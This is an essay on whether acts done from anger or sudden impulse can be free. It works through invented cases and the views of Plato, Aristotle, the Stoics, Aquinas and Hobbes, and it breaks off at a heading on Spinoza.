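# Does free will require rational, impulse-controlled choice?

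## The question, and what counts as acting on emotion or impulse

Free will is the control over one's choices and actions that most philosophers think moral responsibility requires. A person is morally responsible for an act when her relation to it makes praise or blame fitting. Philosophers since Plato have disagreed about whether someone has this control when she acts in anger, or on a sudden urge, without weighing any reasons. One long tradition holds that she does not, because passion moved her and she did not choose the act.

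Three invented cases illustrate the question. Mara's cousin insults her at dinner, and within a second she throws a glass at him. Tom pulls a child from the path of a car before he has thought about it. A week after the dinner, Mara calmly writes her cousin a cruel letter, choosing each phrase to hurt him. It is natural to admire Tom and to blame Mara for both the glass and the letter, though perhaps a little less for the glass. If the tradition is right that free will requires rational, impulse-controlled choice, only the letter was a free choice, and Tom deserves about as much credit for the rescue as he would for a reflex.

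### The argument

The reasoning behind that verdict has three premises and a conclusion.

1. A free choice is one that the agent herself makes.
2. The agent is her power to reason, or at any rate acts only through it.
3. Emotion and impulse bypass that power.
4. So an act that emotion or impulse drives is not a free choice.

Few people would dispute premise 1. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Free Will* (2002), when philosophers call a free act "up to" the agent, they mean that she was able to do otherwise, that she was the source of the act, or both. Premise 1 is about her being the source of the act.

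Most of the philosophy is in premise 2. Christine Tappolet, in *Self-control and Akrasia* (2017), finds it in Aristotle's remark that "reason more than anything else is man." Joshua Knobe, a philosopher and cognitive scientist at Yale, described the same view to Quartz, saying that you are your true self only while you are reasoning and weighing the considerations for and against. Knobe was not convinced that free will has much to do with reasoning. He said that on a rival view, a free act is one that expresses who you are, and an impulse may do that better than reflection.

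Premise 3 is a psychological claim that could turn out to be false. Eben, Billieux and Verbruggen (2020), in *Clarifying the Role of Negative Emotions in the Origin and Control of Impulsive Actions*, build on the emotion theorist Nico Frijda's account of how an emotion leads to action. First the person appraises an event, or judges it very fast on the basis of past experience. The appraisal makes her ready to act. The gap between how things are and how she wants them to be then arouses her, and she feels this as urgency. In the simplest case she takes the first action available, whether or not it suits the situation. She does this without deliberating, but the sequence still starts with a judgment of some kind. Mara, for example, throws the glass because she took the remark as an insult. Someone who counts that quick appraisal as a use of reason will reject premise 3.

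### Emotional, impulsive, akratic and compelled acts

The word "drives" is also a problem because it covers at least four different things, each of which can happen without the others.

An act is emotional if its main cause is an emotion the person feels at the time, such as anger, fear or compassion. It need not be fast. Suppose a woman is furious at how a hospital treated her father. She spends three weeks writing a formal complaint, rereads it, decides that it is fair and sends it. She would never have written it without the anger, yet she deliberated throughout, did what she thought best and could have stopped at any point.

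An impulsive act is an intentional act that someone does on an urge, without deliberation. For example, a man walking past an open piano strikes a key. He feels little or no emotion, he doesn't think he should refrain, and nothing would have prevented him from walking on.

An akratic, or weak-willed, act is an intentional act against the agent's own judgment of what is best. (*Akrasia* is Greek for lack of mastery.) Donald Davidson gave three conditions for such an act in a 1970 paper, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008) sets out: the agent does the act intentionally, she believes that an alternative is open to her, and she judges that the alternative would be better, all things considered. J. L. Austin argued that giving in to temptation need not involve a struggle. In his example, the ice cream at a formal dinner comes in exactly one segment per guest,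 and he takes two without snatching or wolfing them down. "We often succumb to temptation with calm and even with finesse," he wrote. Austin left it open whether the diner goes against his principles. If he does, and has thought the matter over, his act is akratic without being emotional, impulsive or compelled.

A compelled act comes from a desire that the agent is unable to resist. The examples that come to mind first are people in terror or despair, which is probably why compulsion and strong emotion get confused. Harry Frankfurt's "willing addict" separates them. This man wants his drug and also wants to go on wanting it. If the craving faded he would do whatever was necessary to get it back, as Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Frankfurt's Theory* puts the case. Let him take his dose every evening at six, in good spirits, according to a plan he approves of. He is not acting on a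 whim or against his judgment, and no emotion has hold of him. Still, if the craving really is irresistible, he could not have abstained. (Whether real addicts have desires like that is a separate question, and an empirical one.)

It matters which of these labels an act gets. R. M. Hare, a moral philosopher of the 1950s and 1960s, held that nobody can sincerely judge that she ought to do something, be able to do it, and fail to do it. He therefore had to explain Medea, who in the Greek legend kills her children in a rage although she knows that it is wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued that she was literally helpless, so an act that looked emotional and akratic was in fact compelled. Perhaps Hare was right about Medea, but nothing in the story of the dinner suggests that Mara was helpless too, because the speed of her throw does not show that she was unable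 to hold back. Her throw was emotional and impulsive. It was akratic only if she judged, as her arm moved, that she had better not, and a second leaves little time for that. Tom's rescue was impulsive and may not have involved much emotion. The letter is none of the four, provided that Mara's calm was real and she thought sending it was the best thing to do.

Psychiatrists use some of these words differently. To them, a compulsive act is typically persistent and rigid, feels alien to the person, and serves to relieve distress, while an impulsive act is unplanned and aims at pleasure. *Overlapping Spectrum of Impulsivity and Compulsivity Across Psychiatric Disorders* gives the example of gambling, which is impulsive when the gambler wants excitement and closer to compulsive when he wants to escape a bad mood. Either gambler may be able to resist the urge, so psychiatrists can call an act compulsive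 even if the person could have resisted it.

Psychologists also distinguish impulsive action from impulsive choice. Eben and colleagues describe an impulsive action as one carried out without much forethought, such as smashing a dead coffee machine without checking whether it is plugged in. In the laboratory, researchers usually study this as failed inhibition. In the stop-signal task, for example, participants respond as quickly as they can on most trials but must cancel the response when an occasional signal appears. An impulsive choice is a preference for a small reward now over a larger one later, such as 10 euros today instead of 15 in a month. Someone might take the 10 euros after an hour's thought because her rent is due. Researchers would classify this as an impulsive choice, though it is not an impulsive act in the philosophers' sense.

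In rodents, measures of the two laboratory notions of impulsivity often go together, according to *The mesocorticolimbic system in stimulant use disorder*, but the human evidence is less clear. Statistical analyses of tasks for inhibition, delay of gratification and risk-taking have found no single impulsivity factor, and task results often correlate only weakly with what people report about themselves, as *Emotion-related impulsivity and risky decision-making* notes. Much of the literature relies on these self-reports. Gebru, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026), in *Impulsivity during adolescent development*, reviewed 51 studies from an American project that follows nearly 12,000 children. Forty-two used a questionnaire on urgency and related traits, and only 20 used any task. So a finding about "impulsive people" may not be about failed inhibition, and neither kind of finding necessarily tells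 us much about Mara. Of the two laboratory notions, impulsive action is closer to her case, but Eben and colleagues themselves doubt that tasks with neutral stimuli and external stop signals capture what happens when people snap.

### Control, knowledge and determinism

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) describes two conditions that philosophers usually place on moral responsibility. The control condition concerns whether the agent had enough control over, or freedom in, what she did. The epistemic condition, or knowledge condition, concerns whether she was in a position to understand what she was doing and what would come of it. Many writers require awareness or true belief rather than knowledge. One reason is that a person who believes she is doing wrong seems to have no excuse merely because her belief falls short of knowledge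 (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility*).

Free will concerns the control condition. Philosophers often take it to be whatever capacity, or set of capacities, a person needs to meet that condition (Timpe 2018). The three cases are meant to test control alone, so Mara knows that she is holding a glass and that her cousin is sitting opposite, and Tom sees the child and the car.

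Determinism is the thesis that earlier events and the laws of nature fix every later event, so that only one future is possible. Compatibilists hold that free will can exist even if determinism is true, and incompatibilists hold that it cannot. Incompatibilists who think we have free will are called libertarians. Free-will sceptics hold that nobody has the free will that deserved blame requires. In this debate, an agent who deserves blame deserves it just because she did the act, given its moral status, and not because blaming her would do some good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes this sense of "deserved" from the philosopher Derk Pereboom.

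The argument about emotion and impulse is independent of the debate over determinism. If determinism is true, earlier events fixed the letter just as firmly as the glass, so determinism gives no reason for the distinction the tradition draws between the two acts. A compatibilist can accept the argument from premises 1 to 3, while a libertarian can reject it.

### Having the power to reason and using it

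There are two views of what it takes for an act to come from the agent's reason, and much of the later debate depends on the difference between them. According to the exercise requirement, an act is free only if rational deliberation and self-control actually produced it. Self-control is the ability to act in line with one's judgment or intention despite contrary desires. According to the capacity requirement, an act is free only if the agent was able to recognise and act on reasons, whether or not she used that ability.

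These requirements can give different answers about Mara's glass. She threw it without deliberation or self-control, so on the exercise requirement she did not throw it freely. On the capacity requirement, the answer depends on whether she was able, at that table and in that temper, to see that an insult is no reason to injure someone, and to keep her arm still because of it. One way to find out is to ask what she would have done if her reasons had been different, a test philosophers call reasons-responsiveness. Suppose that her cousin had been holding a baby. If Mara would then have put the glass down, she seems to have had the ability and failed to use it, and the throw was free on the capacity requirement. If she would have thrown it no matter who was in the way, she probably lacked the ability, and the throw was not free on either requirement. The same test applies to Tom, where the question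 is whether he would still have leapt if the thing in the road had been a paper bag.

Defenders of the capacity requirement can accept that a free choice is one the agent herself makes, and even that anger bypassed Mara's reasoning. They reject the argument's claim that an agent acts only through her reason, if this means that she must use it every time. Michael Smith used the idea of a rational capacity to distinguish weakness from compulsion. On his view, as Tappolet reports it, the weak-willed person has the capacity to bring her desires into line with her judgment but does not exercise it, while the compulsive person lacks the capacity.

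Both requirements have drawbacks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Responsibility* points out that most of what people do is spontaneous and unreflective. Several philosophers hold us responsible for a good part of it, including blurted remarks and things we forget or fail to notice, but the exercise requirement could excuse nearly all of it. Its defenders can reply by tracing, which grounds responsibility for an act done without control in an earlier act done with control. Perhaps Mara decided years ago not to bother about her temper. But blaming her for neglecting her temper is different from blaming her for the glass. Tappolet says of irresistible urges that we might blame a person for never having developed the self-control she needed, but that this is a distinct failure.

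The capacity requirement is hard to test. It is much easier to say that she could have stopped herself than to check it, because nobody can rerun the dinner with a baby in the cousin's lap.

There may be a position between the two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives a first approximation on which judging someone responsible means seeing her behaviour as arising from powers that she has and has exercised. This amounts to the exercise requirement only if those powers are deliberation and self-control. Tom may have exercised an ability to respond to reasons in leaping, without deliberating at all.

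### Three claims that cannot all be true

Tappolet has put a closely related difficulty in the form of three claims:

1. Self-control excludes akrasia.
2. Akratic acts can be free.
3. Free agency requires self-control.

Freedom seems to require self-control, self-control seems to exclude akrasia, and some akratic acts seem free. Each claim is attractive on its own, but they can't all be true. Tappolet imagines a Ulysses who hears the Sirens without being tied to the mast. No gust of wind pushes him and no compulsive urge forces him, but he jumps overboard while judging that he has decisive reasons not to. This looks like a failure of self-control, yet we would hold him responsible, which suggests that he jumped freely. But it is odd to say that someone who is not in control of himself is free. A person under hypnosis, for example, seems no freer than a marionette, because someone else controls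 what he wants.

Some philosophers, including Hare, Sarah Buss and Gary Watson, deny that akratic acts can be free. Buss argued that nobody acts freely and intentionally in one way while preferring to act in another, and Watson argued in 1977 that the akratic person is no more able to do otherwise than the compulsive one. Their views are the closest modern ones to the tradition about passion, since they too tie free action to the agent's evaluative judgment. Free-will sceptics also deny that akratic acts can be free, but they do so because they think no act is free in the sense that deserved blame requires.

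Defenders of the capacity requirement can take either of two positions, depending on whether they use "self-control" to mean an ability or the use of that ability. If they mean its use, they deny that free agency requires self-control, because Ulysses was free in virtue of being able to control himself, even though he did not. If they mean the ability, they can accept that free agency requires self-control but deny that self-control excludes akrasia, since people often fail to use abilities they have.

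Tappolet also denies that self-control excludes akrasia, but for a different reason. She argues that acting against one's better judgment can itself show self-control when the agent's emotions respond to reasons the agent overlooked in making that judgment.

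## Greek and Roman answers from Plato, Aristotle and the Stoics

### Socrates on being overcome by pleasure

Socrates' answer to Tappolet's puzzle about akratic acts is that there are none. In Plato's *Protagoras* (1924 translation), a dialogue from the early fourth century BC, he starts from most people's belief that a man may know what is best and be able to do it, yet do something else because passion, pleasure, pain, love or fear overcomes him. Socrates says that these people think of knowledge as a slave that any of these feelings can drag about.

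He tests this on a man who eats or drinks what he knows to be bad for him, and who explains that pleasure overcame him. Socrates gets the majority to admit that they call a pleasure bad only when it leads to greater pain or deprives them of greater pleasure later. They can name no other standard. So "good" and "pleasant" are two names for one thing, and Socrates may substitute one for the other. The man's explanation then becomes that he did something bad, knowing it to be bad, because the good overcame him, which sounds ridiculous. It can only mean that he accepted a large evil in exchange for a small good.

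Plato's Socrates argues that a man who gives in to a near pleasure against his own greater good has misjudged the sizes of the pleasures involved. Near pleasures look larger than distant ones, just as near objects do, and only an "art of measurement" corrects the error. Socrates concludes that what people call being overcome by pleasure is ignorance. He adds that nobody who knows, or even believes, that a better course is open to him will take the worse one, and that nobody willingly pursues what he thinks is evil.

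Socrates' argument assumes that pleasure is the only good, which few people would now accept. It also assumes that how much a person wants something depends on how good she thinks it is. The man who says that pleasure overcame him denies this second assumption. He can agree that the fourth drink will bring more pain than pleasure and say that he wanted it anyway. Socrates also puts passion first on his list of things that are supposed to overpower knowledge, but he discusses only pleasure and, later, fear, and never addresses anger separately.

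On the Socratic view, hitting her cousin looked better to Mara than it was because the satisfaction was so close. She made a mistake, so she did not do wrong willingly. The same is true of the letter, which she also misjudged, even though she had a week to consider it instead of a second. Socrates therefore gives the tradition no reason to treat the glass and the letter differently.

### Plato's divided soul

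In Book IV of the *Republic*, Plato argues that the mind can be in the kind of conflict that Socrates denied. He starts from the principle that one thing cannot, in the same part of itself and in relation to the same object, do opposite things at the same time. An archer can push and pull a bow at once only because one hand pushes and the other pulls. When a thirsty man refuses to drink, something in him draws him towards the water while something holds him back. By Plato's principle, these must be two different things in him, which he calls appetite and reason.

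Plato argues that thirst is a desire only for drink, just as "greater" is simply relative to "less". He is answering a possible objection that everyone desires good drink, since everyone desires the good. If he is right, a desire can move someone without containing any estimate of what is best, and Socrates' second assumption is false.

Plato adds a third part, spirit, which is the part that gets angry. To show that it differs from appetite, he tells of Leontius, who was walking up from the Piraeus when he saw corpses at the place of execution. Leontius wanted to look but was disgusted at himself, and for a while he covered his eyes. Then he gave in to the desire, forced his eyes open and ran up to the bodies, calling his eyes wretches and telling them to take their fill. His anger opposed his desire, so the two cannot be the same. Spirit also differs from reason, because small children are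 full of spirit long before they can reason.

Plato views anger fairly favorably. He thinks spirit sides with reason against appetite unless a bad upbringing has corrupted it, and he compares spirit to a dog that the shepherd can call off. A man who believes he has been wronged boils with anger on behalf of what he takes to be justice, and Mara's anger began this way.

Still, Plato thinks reason ought to rule, and he comes close to saying that reason is the person. Later in the *Republic* he pictures the soul as a many-headed beast, a lion and a human being, all inside one human skin. The human being represents reason, so the image is a vivid version of premise 2 of the argument about emotion and impulse. If Mara is really the small human being inside, then what the lion did at dinner was not quite her act.

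Leontius talks as if he believed something like this, cursing his eyes as though they belonged to somebody else. But he himself opened them and ran, and Plato nowhere says that he was blameless. In the *Laws*, a late work, Plato places killings done in anger between the voluntary and the involuntary. A killer who strikes at once gets two years of exile, and one who nurses his anger and strikes later gets three. So Plato gave the tradition its picture of the self but did not fully accept its conclusion.

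### Aristotle on anger, appetite and choice

Aristotle argues against that picture in the *Nicomachean Ethics*. He says an act is involuntary if the agent acts because of ignorance of the particular facts, such as whom she is hitting or what with, or if something compels her. By compulsion he means that the source of the movement lies outside the agent and that she contributes nothing, as when a wind carries her off. This is narrower than a sense of compulsion that includes acting from an irresistible desire. A voluntary act has its source in an agent who knows the particular facts.

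By this standard, a captain who throws his cargo overboard in a storm acts voluntarily, though no one would do such a thing for its own sake. Aristotle allows pardon for someone who does wrong under pressure that "overstrains human nature and which no one could withstand." But he rejects the excuse that pleasant things compelled someone to act. Everyone acts for the sake of something pleasant or noble, so if that excuse worked, every act would be compulsory.

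Aristotle gives several reasons for thinking that acts done from anger or appetite are not involuntary. If they were, no child or animal would ever act voluntarily. Anyone who calls them involuntary must also either include the fine acts along with the shameful ones, or call only the shameful ones involuntary, which is absurd when both have the same cause. We ought to be angry about some things and to want others, such as health and learning, and it would be odd to call it involuntary when we do. Finally, he says that the irrational passions seem no less human than reason, so acts that come from them are the person's own.

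That last remark contradicts premise 2, but it is more an assertion than an argument, and a follower of Plato could simply disagree. The point about children and animals is also weaker than it looks. Aristotle may be right that a dog acts voluntarily, but nobody thinks the dog is morally responsible, so free will must require more than acting voluntarily in this sense. A defender of the tradition can accept that Mara threw the glass as voluntarily as a dog bites and still ask what makes her blameworthy.

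His point about fine and shameful acts is much harder to answer. If Mara says, "That wasn't me, that was my temper," then Tom must say that the rescue wasn't him either. Someone who holds the tradition's view can accept this and, to be consistent, deny Tom any credit. Most people would find that hard to accept, and those who reject it need to find some other difference between the two acts, since neither agent deliberated.

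Aristotle holds that acts done on the spur of the moment are voluntary but not chosen, and that acts done in anger are the least chosen of all. He would not say, then, that Mara chose to throw the glass. He defines choice (*prohairesis*) strictly, as a deliberate desire for something in our own power. A person forms this desire by starting with an end she wants and asking how to achieve it, then how to achieve that, until she reaches something she can do now. He compares this to working backwards through a problem in geometry. Mara's letter fits the definition well, because she wanted to hurt her cousin, decided that a letter would do it, and picked the phrases.

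The phrase "free choice" in the argument's first premise and conclusion conflates choice with voluntary action, which Aristotle separates. He holds that choice requires rational deliberation, but that praise and blame depend on whether an act was voluntary, which doesn't require deliberation.

Choice still affects how bad the agent is. In Book 5 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle says that someone who knowingly harms another in anger, without deliberating, commits an unjust act, but that this doesn't make them an unjust person. Someone who does the harm by choice is unjust and vicious. This is close to the ordinary verdict that Mara is to blame for both the glass and the letter, but a little less for the glass. Aristotle adds that an angry act starts with the person who caused the anger, which seems to conflict with his claim that voluntary acts start in the agent. He probably means only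 that the other person, in this case Mara's cousin, began the quarrel.

### Impetuosity, weakness and drink

Unlike Socrates, Aristotle thinks people do lack self-control, and in Book 7 he describes two ways this happens. Weak people deliberate and reach a conclusion, but their feelings keep them from standing by it. Impetuous people follow their feelings without deliberating. If Mara lacked self-control at dinner, she was impetuous. Aristotle calls both conditions *akrasia*, so his word covers more than acts against a judgment the agent has actually made. He thinks impetuous people could often avoid losing control by seeing the trouble coming and rousing their reason beforehand, which he compares to escaping being tickled by tickling first.

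Aristotle is also more lenient towards anger than towards appetite. In the preceding chapter of Book 7, he compares anger to a hasty servant who runs off before hearing the whole order, and to a dog that barks at a knock before checking whether it is a friend. An angry person perceives an insult through reason or imagination and reacts as if she had reasoned that such things must be fought. A person moved by appetite needs only to learn that something is pleasant to pursue it. Aristotle gives three more reasons. First, a hot temper is more natural and widespread than a craving for excess. His example is a man who excused beating his father by saying that it ran in the family. Second, angry people act openly, while those who follow appetite scheme. Third, people feel pain when they act in anger, whereas those who insult others wantonly enjoy it.

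Only the comparison with the servant and the dog has much to do with control. Anger may be easier to forgive because it is common, and its openness shows that the angry person is not sly, but a common and open act can be entirely free. The servant matters more because he heard part of the order. Aristotle would reject premise 3 as well, at least for anger, because Mara's reason was at work and she acted before it had finished. He still counts acting on a half-heard order as a failure.

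Drunkenness differs because it can take away knowledge of what one is doing. Aristotle mentions laws that doubled the penalty for drunk offenders, since they could have avoided getting drunk and their drunkenness caused their ignorance. This is an early case of tracing, and Aristotle extends it to character. Unjust and self-indulgent people may be unable to change now, but they could once have avoided becoming that way, just as a man can't call back a stone he has thrown but could have chosen not to throw it. Mara may well have let her temper grow by indulging it, but Aristotle can blame her for throwing the glass without that history, because she knew what she was doing and the throw had its source in her.

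Aristotle says that a man who stays fearless in a sudden alarm seems braver than one who stays fearless in a danger he foresaw, because people can prepare for a foreseen danger by calculation but must meet a sudden one from their settled character. On this view, Tom's lack of deliberation counts in his favour. But Aristotle does not call someone brave for rushing into danger out of pain or passion, like a wounded animal, without seeing the peril or caring whether the act is noble. Tom gets full credit only if years of caring about other people's safety made him the sort of man who leaps. He gets much less if he acted on a surge of excitement that would also have sent him after a hat.

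### The Stoics on assent

The Stoics, whose school Zeno founded in Athens around 300 BC, agreed with Plato that reason is a person's ruling part, but denied that an adult's mind has any irrational part for it to rule. They held that the mind has a single command centre with several powers, and that emotion is one of its activities. They explained what Plato had described as a fight between Leontius's anger and his desire as one mind switching between two judgments too fast for Leontius to notice.

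An act begins with an impression, the way something strikes the mind. Zeno defined it as an imprint on the soul, and according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chrysippus*, his successors disputed what he meant. Mara has the impression that her cousin has insulted her and that she ought to pay him back. She may then assent, meaning that she accepts the impression as true. Assent produces an impulse, a movement of the mind towards action, and she throws. In one of his letters, the Roman statesman Seneca puts the impulse before the assent that confirms it. *Chrysippus on Retribution and Rehabilitation* (Paulo Ferreira, 2013) discusses this unusual order. In either order, a rational adult never acts without assenting.

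The Stoics defined a passion as an excessive impulse. Chrysippus, the school's third head, explained this with a comparison that the physician Galen preserved. A man who is walking can stop or turn whenever he likes. When he runs, his legs carry him past the point where he wants to stop, even though he decided to run and nobody pushed him.

Seneca gives the fullest surviving account of how this works in anger. In *On Anger*, in *Seneca's Essays Volume I* (1928), he asks whether anger follows directly on the impression of an injury or needs the mind's assent. He answers that it needs assent, because it is too complicated to be a reflex. The angry person has understood something, resented it, condemned it and set out to avenge it. He separates three movements:

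1. A shock, which is involuntary. Reason can no more prevent it than it can prevent a yawn when someone else yawns.
2. A judgment, to which the will contributes: it is right for me to take revenge, because he has injured me.
3. Rage, in which the person wants revenge whether or not it is right, and reason has lost all control.

Seneca gives examples of the first of these. People shiver when cold water hits them, blush at foul language and feel dizzy at the edge of a cliff. Even the bravest soldier may turn pale as he puts on his armour. In Seneca's view, none of this is fear or anger, because a passion consists in giving in to the shock and following it up.

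Once Mara is in a rage, she may be as unable to stop as the runner, but the Stoics still hold her responsible because she accepted the judgment that led to it. Katja Vogt, a scholar of ancient philosophy, notes that the word "affections" would stress the passive side of emotion, whereas Stoic emotions depend on our active assent. The Stoics can also answer the question Aristotle left open about the dog. Animals and small children have impressions and impulses, but they cannot assess an impression and accept or reject it. Mara, as an adult, can do this, so her anger is her own doing in a way that theirs is not.

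The Stoics therefore accept premise 2 and reject premise 3. In their view, Mara's anger is her reason working badly, so it doesn't bypass her reason. The same analysis covers Tom, whose speed alone doesn't settle whether he acted rationally. If he accepted, however quickly, that he should help the child, he acted as a rational agent. If his legs moved before he had accepted anything, the rescue was an involuntary movement that happened to help.

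### Fate and the cylinder

The Stoics also believed that fate determines everything through an unbroken chain of causes. Their critics objected that assent then could not justify blame. Cicero reports their argument in *de Fato* (1914 translation). If everything happens by fate, everything has an earlier cause. If the cause of an impulse is not in our power, neither the impulse nor the acts that result from it are in our power. The critics concluded that praise, blame, honours and punishments are all unjust.

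Chrysippus answered by distinguishing two kinds of cause. A push starts a cylinder moving down a slope, but the cylinder rolls because it is round. A cone given the same push spins instead. The push is only an auxiliary cause, and the shape is the principal one. Similarly, the cousin's remark set off Mara's impression, but her own character explains why she assented to it when another guest might have laughed. Aulus Gellius, in *Noctes Atticae* (1927 translation), adds that Chrysippus had no patience with wrongdoers who take refuge in fate as if it were a temple.

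This is an early form of compatibilism, and it has an obvious weakness, because the cylinder did not make itself round. Chrysippus did not deny this, and according to Gellius he said that bad characters are themselves fated to do wrong. Cicero thought that Chrysippus had tried to take a middle position but had ended up supporting the necessity he wanted to avoid.

Ferreira defends Chrysippus by arguing that he changed the question. His critics took "up to us" to mean that we are the ultimate origin of an act, whereas Chrysippus took it to mean that our own nature is the sufficient cause of the act. Ferreira argues that Chrysippus changed the idea of just punishment to match, from retribution to reforming the offender. If so, the cylinder analogy shows that the throw was really Mara's and that there may be some point in correcting her. It does not show that she deserves to suffer for it, nor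 did Chrysippus intend it to.

### Does every adult passion include assent?

The Stoics claimed that every adult passion involves assent, so a single passion without it would refute them. Posidonius, a Stoic of the first century BC, thought there were many. He objected that music without words stirs people's emotions, although it gives them nothing to agree with. He also observed that grief fades over the years while the mourner still believes that her loss was terrible. He concluded that Plato had been right about the irrational powers of the soul. In *Seneca's Defence: First Movements as Answering Posidonius*, Richard Sorabji reads Seneca's account of involuntary shocks as a reply on Chrysippus's behalf. The reply works quite well for music, since Seneca can say that a listener feels only the beginnings of an emotion. It is less convincing for grief, which lasts longer than a momentary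 shock and may fade without any change of mind.

One of Seneca's examples also poses a problem for his account. Alexander the Great is said to have reached for his weapons when a musician played the flute, and Seneca says this happened without assent. But reaching for a weapon goes well beyond turning pale, and if Alexander's arm could do that before he had assented, perhaps Mara's could too. Seneca's best answer is that nobody can seek revenge without the mind being aware of it. Mara threw the glass at a man because he had insulted her, while Alexander was reaching for his weapons against no one.

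That answer shows that Mara took the remark as an insult, but not that she accepted that she ought to hit him for it. In Frijda's account of emotion, a very fast appraisal makes a person ready to act. That appraisal includes taking the remark as an insult, but not obviously accepting that she ought to hit him. The difference is easier to see in someone who is terrified throughout a long flight while sincerely judging that the aeroplane is safe. A Stoic may reply that the passenger's fear is only a prolonged shock, or that he keeps assenting and changing his mind too fast to notice. If both replies are available, it is hard to imagine any evidence against the theory, which is a reason to trust it less. The Stoics were probably right about much anger, including anger that arrives quickly, but they give no good reason to think that every adult passion includes assent.

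Even if Mara did assent, she may not have been able to withhold it. People cannot usually decide what to believe, and an insult may be as hard to doubt as daylight. Seneca thought discipline could subdue any passion, and pointed out that people train themselves to walk tightropes and to go without wine or sleep for much smaller rewards. But such training takes years, so Mara could not have done it in the second she had to respond.

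## Passion, deliberation and the freedom to do wrong, from Aquinas to Sidgwick

### Aquinas on passion and guilt

Aristotle left it unclear why people deserve blame for their voluntary acts when dogs, which also act voluntarily, do not. Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian, answered this in *Question 6. The voluntary and the involuntary*, part of his main work. A dog sees what it wants and goes for it at once. A human being can also think of the thing as a goal, consider different ways to achieve it, and go ahead or not as a result. Aquinas calls only this second kind of action perfectly voluntary and reserves praise and blame for it. He says people are masters of their acts because they can deliberate about them. Mara could deliberate, whether or not she did so at dinner.

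He then argues that desire makes an act voluntary rather than involuntary, because an act is voluntary when the will moves towards it, and desire inclines the will to move. There is a stronger case that fear makes an act involuntary, since the captain in the storm still hates losing his cargo as he throws it overboard. Someone who gives in to a temptation he had resolved to resist has no such reluctance, because his will has changed. He acts against his earlier purpose but not against what he now desires.

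Passion can still reduce a person's guilt, as Aquinas explains in Question 77 of *The Summa Theologica* (1947 translation). It cannot move her will directly, but it distracts her and changes how good or bad things seem to her, much as the state of someone's tongue changes how food tastes. Mara may know that she must not injure people and still, in her anger, fail to apply this to her cousin.

How far this excuses her depends on when the passion came and how strong it was. Passion that comes before the judgment lessens her guilt, because an act is less under our control when passion prompts our reason and will to do it. Passion that comes afterwards doesn't lessen it, so if Mara worked herself into a fury as she wrote the letter, the fury would only show how much she wanted to hurt him. A passion that takes away her use of reason altogether excuses her completely if something like illness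 caused it, but not if she willingly brought it on, just as drink doesn't excuse a man who got drunk on purpose. If she keeps some use of reason, Aquinas thinks she can still turn her mind to other things, or at least keep the passion from having its full effect, so she remains guilty to some degree.

This gives the ordinary verdict on Mara by using both the capacity requirement and the exercise requirement. She is guilty of throwing the glass because she was able to reason, but she is less guilty because she used her reason less than she did with the letter. The rule is consistent when applied to good deeds, but the result is odd. Aquinas says that pity adds to the merit of an act if it follows a judgment of reason, but takes away from the merit if it comes first. If Tom leapt out of pity, he deserves less praise than a man who judged that he ought to help and then felt sorry for the child.

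Aquinas also doesn't help much with an act as fast as Mara's. He accepts that reason cannot intervene in sudden movements, and that such a movement is therefore not a mortal sin, the kind that turns someone away from God. But he says that nobody goes suddenly from passion to a sinful act. He is thinking of murders and adulteries, most of which do take a while, whereas Mara's throw took about a second. Either her reason had no time to intervene, in which case Aquinas should excuse her more than he does, or reason can intervene very fast, which he gives no grounds for believing.

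### Hobbes on having no time to think

In 1645 Thomas Hobbes and John Bramhall, an Anglican bishop, debated free will before the Marquess of Newcastle, and they argued in print for years afterward. Bramhall was a libertarian who also accepted most of the traditional view of passion. He held that a free act requires deliberation and rational choice. He thought children, madmen and animals act spontaneously but without either, as does an adult who strikes or insults someone in anger without stopping to think.

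Hobbes replied in *Of Liberty and Necessity* (1654) that deliberation is simpler than Bramhall supposed. A horse shies at a strange figure, then comes on again to avoid the spur. A person deliberates in much the same way, as hope draws him forward and fear drives him back. For Hobbes, the will is the last of these appetites before he acts, not a separate power that surveys them and picks one. In *Leviathan* (1651), he accepts that beasts therefore deliberate too.

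Hobbes says that when someone has no time to think, her act follows whatever thought she has at that moment of the good or evil that will come of it. In sudden anger this is the thought of revenge, and in sudden fear the thought of escape. Because she has only one appetite, it is also her last, and the act that follows from it is voluntary. On this account, Mara threw the glass as voluntarily as she wrote the letter.

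*Of Liberty and Necessity* gives two more arguments for this conclusion. One is that it is reasonable to punish rash acts, which would be unjust if they were not voluntary. This won't persuade anyone who doubts that rash acts are free, since she will also doubt that punishing them is just. The other is that no act, however sudden, is without deliberation, because the agent has had his whole life to think about acts of that kind. Everyone except a very young child has considered when he may hit people. So a man who kills in sudden anger may justly be put to death, because all the time he has had to think about killing "shall be held for one continual deliberation."

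This reply is ingenious, but it doesn't seem to show that Mara chose to throw the glass. Over the years she has presumably considered whether to hit people who annoy her and decided against it. If those years were one long deliberation, she threw the glass in spite of its result. They do show that she had every chance to learn better, which is a good answer to someone who pleads ignorance. Hobbes's wording, "shall be held", also sounds more like a rule for judges than a description of what goes on in an angry person's mind.

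Bramhall had quoted Medea, who says in Ovid's poem that she sees and approves the better course but follows the worse. Hobbes calls the line pretty but untrue. He says Medea saw many reasons to spare her children, but her last judgment was that immediate revenge on her husband outweighed them all. Hare later described her as helpless, whereas Hobbes thinks she did what seemed best to her at the time. Hobbes therefore leaves no more room than Hare for a free act against one's present judgment.

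The main weakness of Hobbes's view is that it requires too little for freedom. He defines liberty as the absence of impediments outside the agent's own nature, so water is free to run down its channel. He says that people are compelled only when fear makes them willing to act, so those who act from love, revenge or lust are not compelled, even though causes necessitate what they do. By this definition, an addict with an irresistible craving takes his drug as freely as other people drink tea. Hobbes cannot distinguish a person who fails to stop herself from one who is unable to. He may not have seen this as a problem, because he justified punishment by its future effects. In his view, hanging a thief is just even if temptation necessitated the theft, because it deters others.

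### Spinoza on bondage

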